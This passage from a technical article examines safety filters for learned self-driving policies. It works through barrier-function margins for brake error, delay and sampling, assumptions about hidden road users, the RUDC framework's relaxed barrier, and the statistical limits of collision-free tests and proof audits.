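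The trade-off looks modest only because the method assumes that the errors are normally distributed with a known mean and variance. The probability applies only to a single step, as in Cheng and colleagues' filter. Udatha and colleagues also use the condition as a training constraint that has to hold on average over the policy's actions, which is weaker than filtering each action.

The researchers tested the method on merges with one other car, in the simulator CARLA and on recordings from a US highway. Their plots show the ego vehicle keeping its distance in individual merges, but these examples aren't enough to estimate a collision rate. The other car didn't react to the ego vehicle. The researchers consider this the harder case, but a driver who speeds up to close the gap would be even harder to handle.

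None of these methods helps if the sensors miss a road user. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm* collected comments on the 2020 verification method by Pek and colleagues. John McDermid of the University of York points out there that a car may misclassify an object or mistake two vehicles for one. If the planner and the safety check use the same sensors, both receive the same false information. Separate sensors for the check would reduce this risk, but McDermid expects manufacturers to use one set for both to save money.

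Dirk Stenkamp, president of Germany's TÜV Association, which represents technical inspection companies, also commented on safety in June 2026, after a road test of the automated car Edgar in Berlin. He said it depends on how reliably a vehicle detects its surroundings and interprets traffic, as well as on vehicle technology, All About Industries reported.

### Weak brakes and late commands

Load, slope and worn tyres all change how a car responds to its brakes. Suppose the ego vehicle's deceleration can fall short of the command by up to 1 m/s². A robust CBF requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst such error:

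∇h·(f + gu) + w ≥ −γh for every possible w,

where w is the effect of the error on dh/dt.

In the example, this lowers the acceleration limit by 1 m/s², from 0.75 to −0.25. But at the edge of the safe set, the filter would have to command braking at 9 m/s², which the car can't do. The designer therefore also has to change h by calculating the ego vehicle's stopping distance with the 7 m/s² that it can always achieve. This reduces h to 24.8 m and the limit to −2.2 m/s², and full braking again satisfies the condition at every safe state. With the new h, the ego vehicle has to stay 42 m behind its leader at a steady 30 m/s, instead of 30 m.

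A robust proof still depends on the chosen error limit. Wang and Althoff therefore call for conformance checking, which compares recordings of the real vehicle with the model to make sure the model includes everything the vehicle did. The recordings have to cover bad conditions, because a check on dry roads can't confirm the braking limit for ice.

Delay has a similar effect. If a command takes 0.2 seconds to act, a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m before it does, and the usual reaction-time term vδ covers that distance. But if the car was accelerating at 2 m/s², the speed it gains during the delay adds another 1.5 m to the total stopping distance. It is more accurate to predict the state at the moment the command takes effect and apply the filter to that state.

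The prediction has to use the longest possible delay, including computing time. For example, if a filter takes 22 milliseconds on average but sometimes almost 60, the prediction has to allow for the car travelling 1.8 m at 30 m/s during that delay, rather than 0.7 m.

### Between two decisions

A safety layer that checks for collisions only at discrete times can miss one that happens between checks. Suppose two cars cross at a junction and their corners would overlap for 1 m of relative travel. At a relative speed of 14 m/s, the overlap would last about 0.07 seconds, so it could begin and end between two checks 0.1 seconds apart.

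Xu and colleagues' guarantee has this gap, and their simulation advances in the same 0.1-second steps, so it can't reveal what happens in between.

Set-based prediction avoids this gap by covering whole time intervals, which makes the occupied areas larger. For a car at 14 m/s, an interval of 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 m to the area's length.

A sampled-data CBF instead adds a margin to the barrier condition to cover the most that its two sides could change before the next decision. This keeps the condition true throughout each step, and the margin shrinks when the computer makes decisions more often. In the cruise-control example, the limit drops from 0.75 m/s² in continuous time to about −0.05 m/s² with ten decisions a second, but only to 0.66 m/s² with a hundred.

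This margin is stricter than safety requires. The discrete condition described for cruise control checks h only at the next decision, where the original limit fell short by just 4 mm. That condition is less cautious, but it requires an accurate prediction of the next state, and for crossing traffic it must be combined with a check on the time between decisions.

### Hidden and rule-breaking road users

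A layer that accounts only for visible road users does not protect against a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. To do so, it has to assume that someone is there. If a pedestrian could appear 8 m ahead, and the ego vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it can pass the van at no more than 33 km/h and still stop in time. On a street lined with parked vehicles, that limit would apply almost everywhere.

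Even this assumption needs a limit on the hidden road user's speed. In the earlier crossing example, seeing 40 m along the road was enough for cross traffic at up to 50 km/h. A car doing 80 km/h covers the 40 m in 1.8 seconds, while the ego vehicle needs 2.4 seconds to cross. To allow for a car at that speed, the ego vehicle would need to see 64 m.

A designer could allow for more kinds of illegal behaviour, but would have to decide when. Pek and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption of legal behaviour for some pedestrians. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex, whom the Science Media Centre also quoted, asks how the car would recognise situations that call for this, such as when many children are about but there is no registered school nearby. He also objects that the layer restricts the ego vehicle to legal paths, even where a harmless infringement would prevent a serious crash.

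Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expects the caution required by even the existing assumptions to lead to low speeds and stop-and-go driving. In one of the paper's examples, the car swerves around a pedestrian on the pavement in case they step into the road.

### Relaxing the barrier for a confident policy

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, try to recover some of the lost progress. Their framework, RUDC, tightens a barrier filter when the policy's uncertainty, σ, is high and relaxes it when σ is low. It estimates σ with five neural networks, much as Yu and colleagues' intersection method does. The policy maximises the average of the worst 25% of outcomes.

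The filter then enforces

Δh + ŵ + δ(σ) + λh ≥ 0,

where Δh is the predicted change in h over one step and λ sets how quickly h may fall. A neural network supplies ŵ, an estimate of the error in that prediction. The slack δ is positive when σ is low, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. It reaches zero at the 95th percentile of past uncertainty and becomes negative above it. Beyond the 97.5th percentile, the filter tightens twice as quickly.

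The slack therefore weakens the condition in about 95% of situations. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, a positive slack can let the vehicle leave the set, so the paper's claim to maintain safety guarantees is too strong. Confidence is also a poor substitute for a margin. Networks may agree because they were trained on many similar situations, but their agreement doesn't establish whether this particular driver will brake.

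The correction ŵ has a similar weakness. The network learned from 200,000 random actions in the simulator and accurately predicted changes in h on another 100,000. This shows that its typical error is small in that simulator, but a robust CBF requires a limit on the largest error.

Li and colleagues tested the framework at simulated intersections without signals. Violations include collisions and breaches of traffic rules:

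| Method | Mixed routes: success | Mixed routes: frozen | Mixed routes: violations | Dense left turns: success | Dense left turns: frozen | Dense left turns: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% |
| RUDC without the filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed barrier | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
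| RUDC | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

RUDC roughly halved the violations compared with the same method without a filter. With a fixed barrier, the vehicle froze in most runs. RUDC therefore improved the balance between safety and progress, but 4.5–8.8% of its runs still ended in a violation across both tasks and both versions of the method.

Relaxation isn't the only cause of the violations, since they also occurred with the fixed barrier. Li and colleagues model other cars as moving at constant velocity, and they acknowledge that limits on braking and steering can leave the filter without a suitable control. Judged by the six questions, RUDC is a method for reducing risk without a proven guarantee of safety.

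### What a simulated test can show

Simulations are good for finding programming errors and measuring how much a safety layer reduces a vehicle's progress. They are less useful for testing whether the layer's assumptions are true, especially if the simulator shares them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the simulated vehicles obey the same equations as the vehicles in the proof. A collision would have revealed a mistake in the proof or the program, but the tests can't show whether the layer would work on a wet road, where those equations may not hold.

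Recorded traffic becomes less realistic as the ego vehicle departs from the original driver's path. Because the other cars can't react to it, some simulated crashes would not happen on a road. The test also misses crashes that the ego vehicle might provoke, for example by making another car swerve.

It also matters who is at fault in a crash. In Wang and Althoff's test with random actions, other vehicles caused 324 crashes, which do not count against the layer. Excluding them is correct for a claim of legal safety, but a passenger would want to know the total number of crashes and whether a better driver could have avoided some of those 324.

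A record with no collisions is strong evidence of safety only if it covers enough driving. Wang's highway filter caused no collisions in about 900 recorded test scenarios of up to 40 seconds each, or ten hours of driving at most. If the true probability of a collision per scenario is p, the chance of seeing none in 900 independent scenarios is (1 − p)⁹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.33%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of one collision per 300 scenarios, which is at most 3.3 hours of driving.

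A quick way to find this bound is to divide three by the number of trials. It also works for distance:

| Test without a collision | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues: 30 scenarios | about 10% per scenario |
| Wang: 900 scenarios | 0.33% per scenario |
| Bouton and colleagues: 10,000 runs | 0.03% per run |
| Xu and colleagues: 115 km at a roundabout | 2.6 collisions per 100 km |

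These bounds assume independent trials from the kind of traffic the car will drive in. Scenarios cut from the same recording share vehicles and weather, so they contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one collision per million kilometres, testers would need about three million kilometres of driving without a collision. That would take more than three years of continuous driving at 100 km/h, and a change to the software could invalidate the result.

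Papers should also report uncertainty when collisions occur. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested each filter in 1,000 simulated races with small-scale cars. Its new filter had a safe rate of 98.0% (95% confidence interval 96.9–98.7%), and a more cautious filter had a safe rate of 98.2% (97.2–98.9%). The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the races don't show which filter is safer. The new filter clearly made more progress, with 9.6 overtakes per race against 1.0 for the more cautious filter.

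### Tests on real vehicles

The best-known paper on online verification, by Pek and colleagues, used simulation. The team built its virtual test environment from data recorded while driving an autonomous car in the city, according to the Technical University of Munich's announcement, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*. The software looked three to six seconds ahead and always kept an emergency manoeuvre ready. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the method needs considerably more work in the real world before anyone could consider certifying it. McDermid noted that in one of the paper's examples, the car would be on a fail-safe path more than half the time, which could annoy or even endanger other road users.

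Related methods have run on real cars. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek's 2020 dissertation added the BMW runs described earlier, in which some of the traffic was simulated. These drives show that the verification calculations can work with real sensors and actuators, but they did not test a learned policy.

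More recent experiments have put barrier filters between a human driver and the car. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a driver tried to race around an oval track while a learned filter corrected the steering. The filter took about 3 milliseconds per calculation and changed the driver's steering request by up to 0.6 radians (34°). The car stayed on the track, although in a simulation of one bend, the driver's original commands took it past the edge. The test is good evidence that a learned filter can transfer from simulation to a real car, but the track edge doesn't move, so the test did not include the uncertainty of traffic. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Vörös and colleagues with a filter for lane keeping.

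Few of the real-vehicle tests involve a learned policy. The tests by Isele and colleagues, by Nuro, and in *From Learning to Mastery* do, but none shows a learned policy driving in real traffic behind a safety layer with a hard guarantee. Xu and colleagues plan laboratory experiments with their filter.

### Auditing a proof

Defenders of formal verification say that testing alone can't establish whether a learned driver is safe. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that every traffic situation is different, and that even if similar ones were grouped, there would be too many to verify in advance. They therefore verify each planned trajectory while the car is driving, allowing for uncertain measurements and for what other road users might do.

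A proof also lets outsiders look for faults without waiting for a crash. In Udatha and colleagues' derivation of the ramp-merging method, the safety margin contains twice the standard deviation of a certain term, but the printed constraint omits the factor of two. With a target of 95%, using the printed formula would halve the margin and lower the probability to about 79%. A reader can find this slip by hand in a few minutes, whereas measuring the collision rate would reveal it only after many drives and wouldn't identify the cause.

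In the comments on the 2020 paper, Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University fairly objects that there is a big gap between equations and a program that controls a car. Computer-checked proofs, such as those by Rizaldi and colleagues for safe following distances, can narrow that gap, but someone still has to verify the rest of the software and compare the model with the vehicle.

Engineers can then use test drives to measure how often the assumptions fail, which takes far less driving than measuring crashes. Suppose an assumption fails once every 1,000 km, and 1% of these failures lead to a crash. The car then crashes once every 100,000 km. Observing 100 crashes would take ten million kilometres, but recording about 100 failed assumptions would take only 100,000 km. Engineers could then study those failures in simulation to estimate how many would lead to a crash. However, this estimate leaves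 out any failure that the car doesn't record, such as when its sensors never detect a cyclist.
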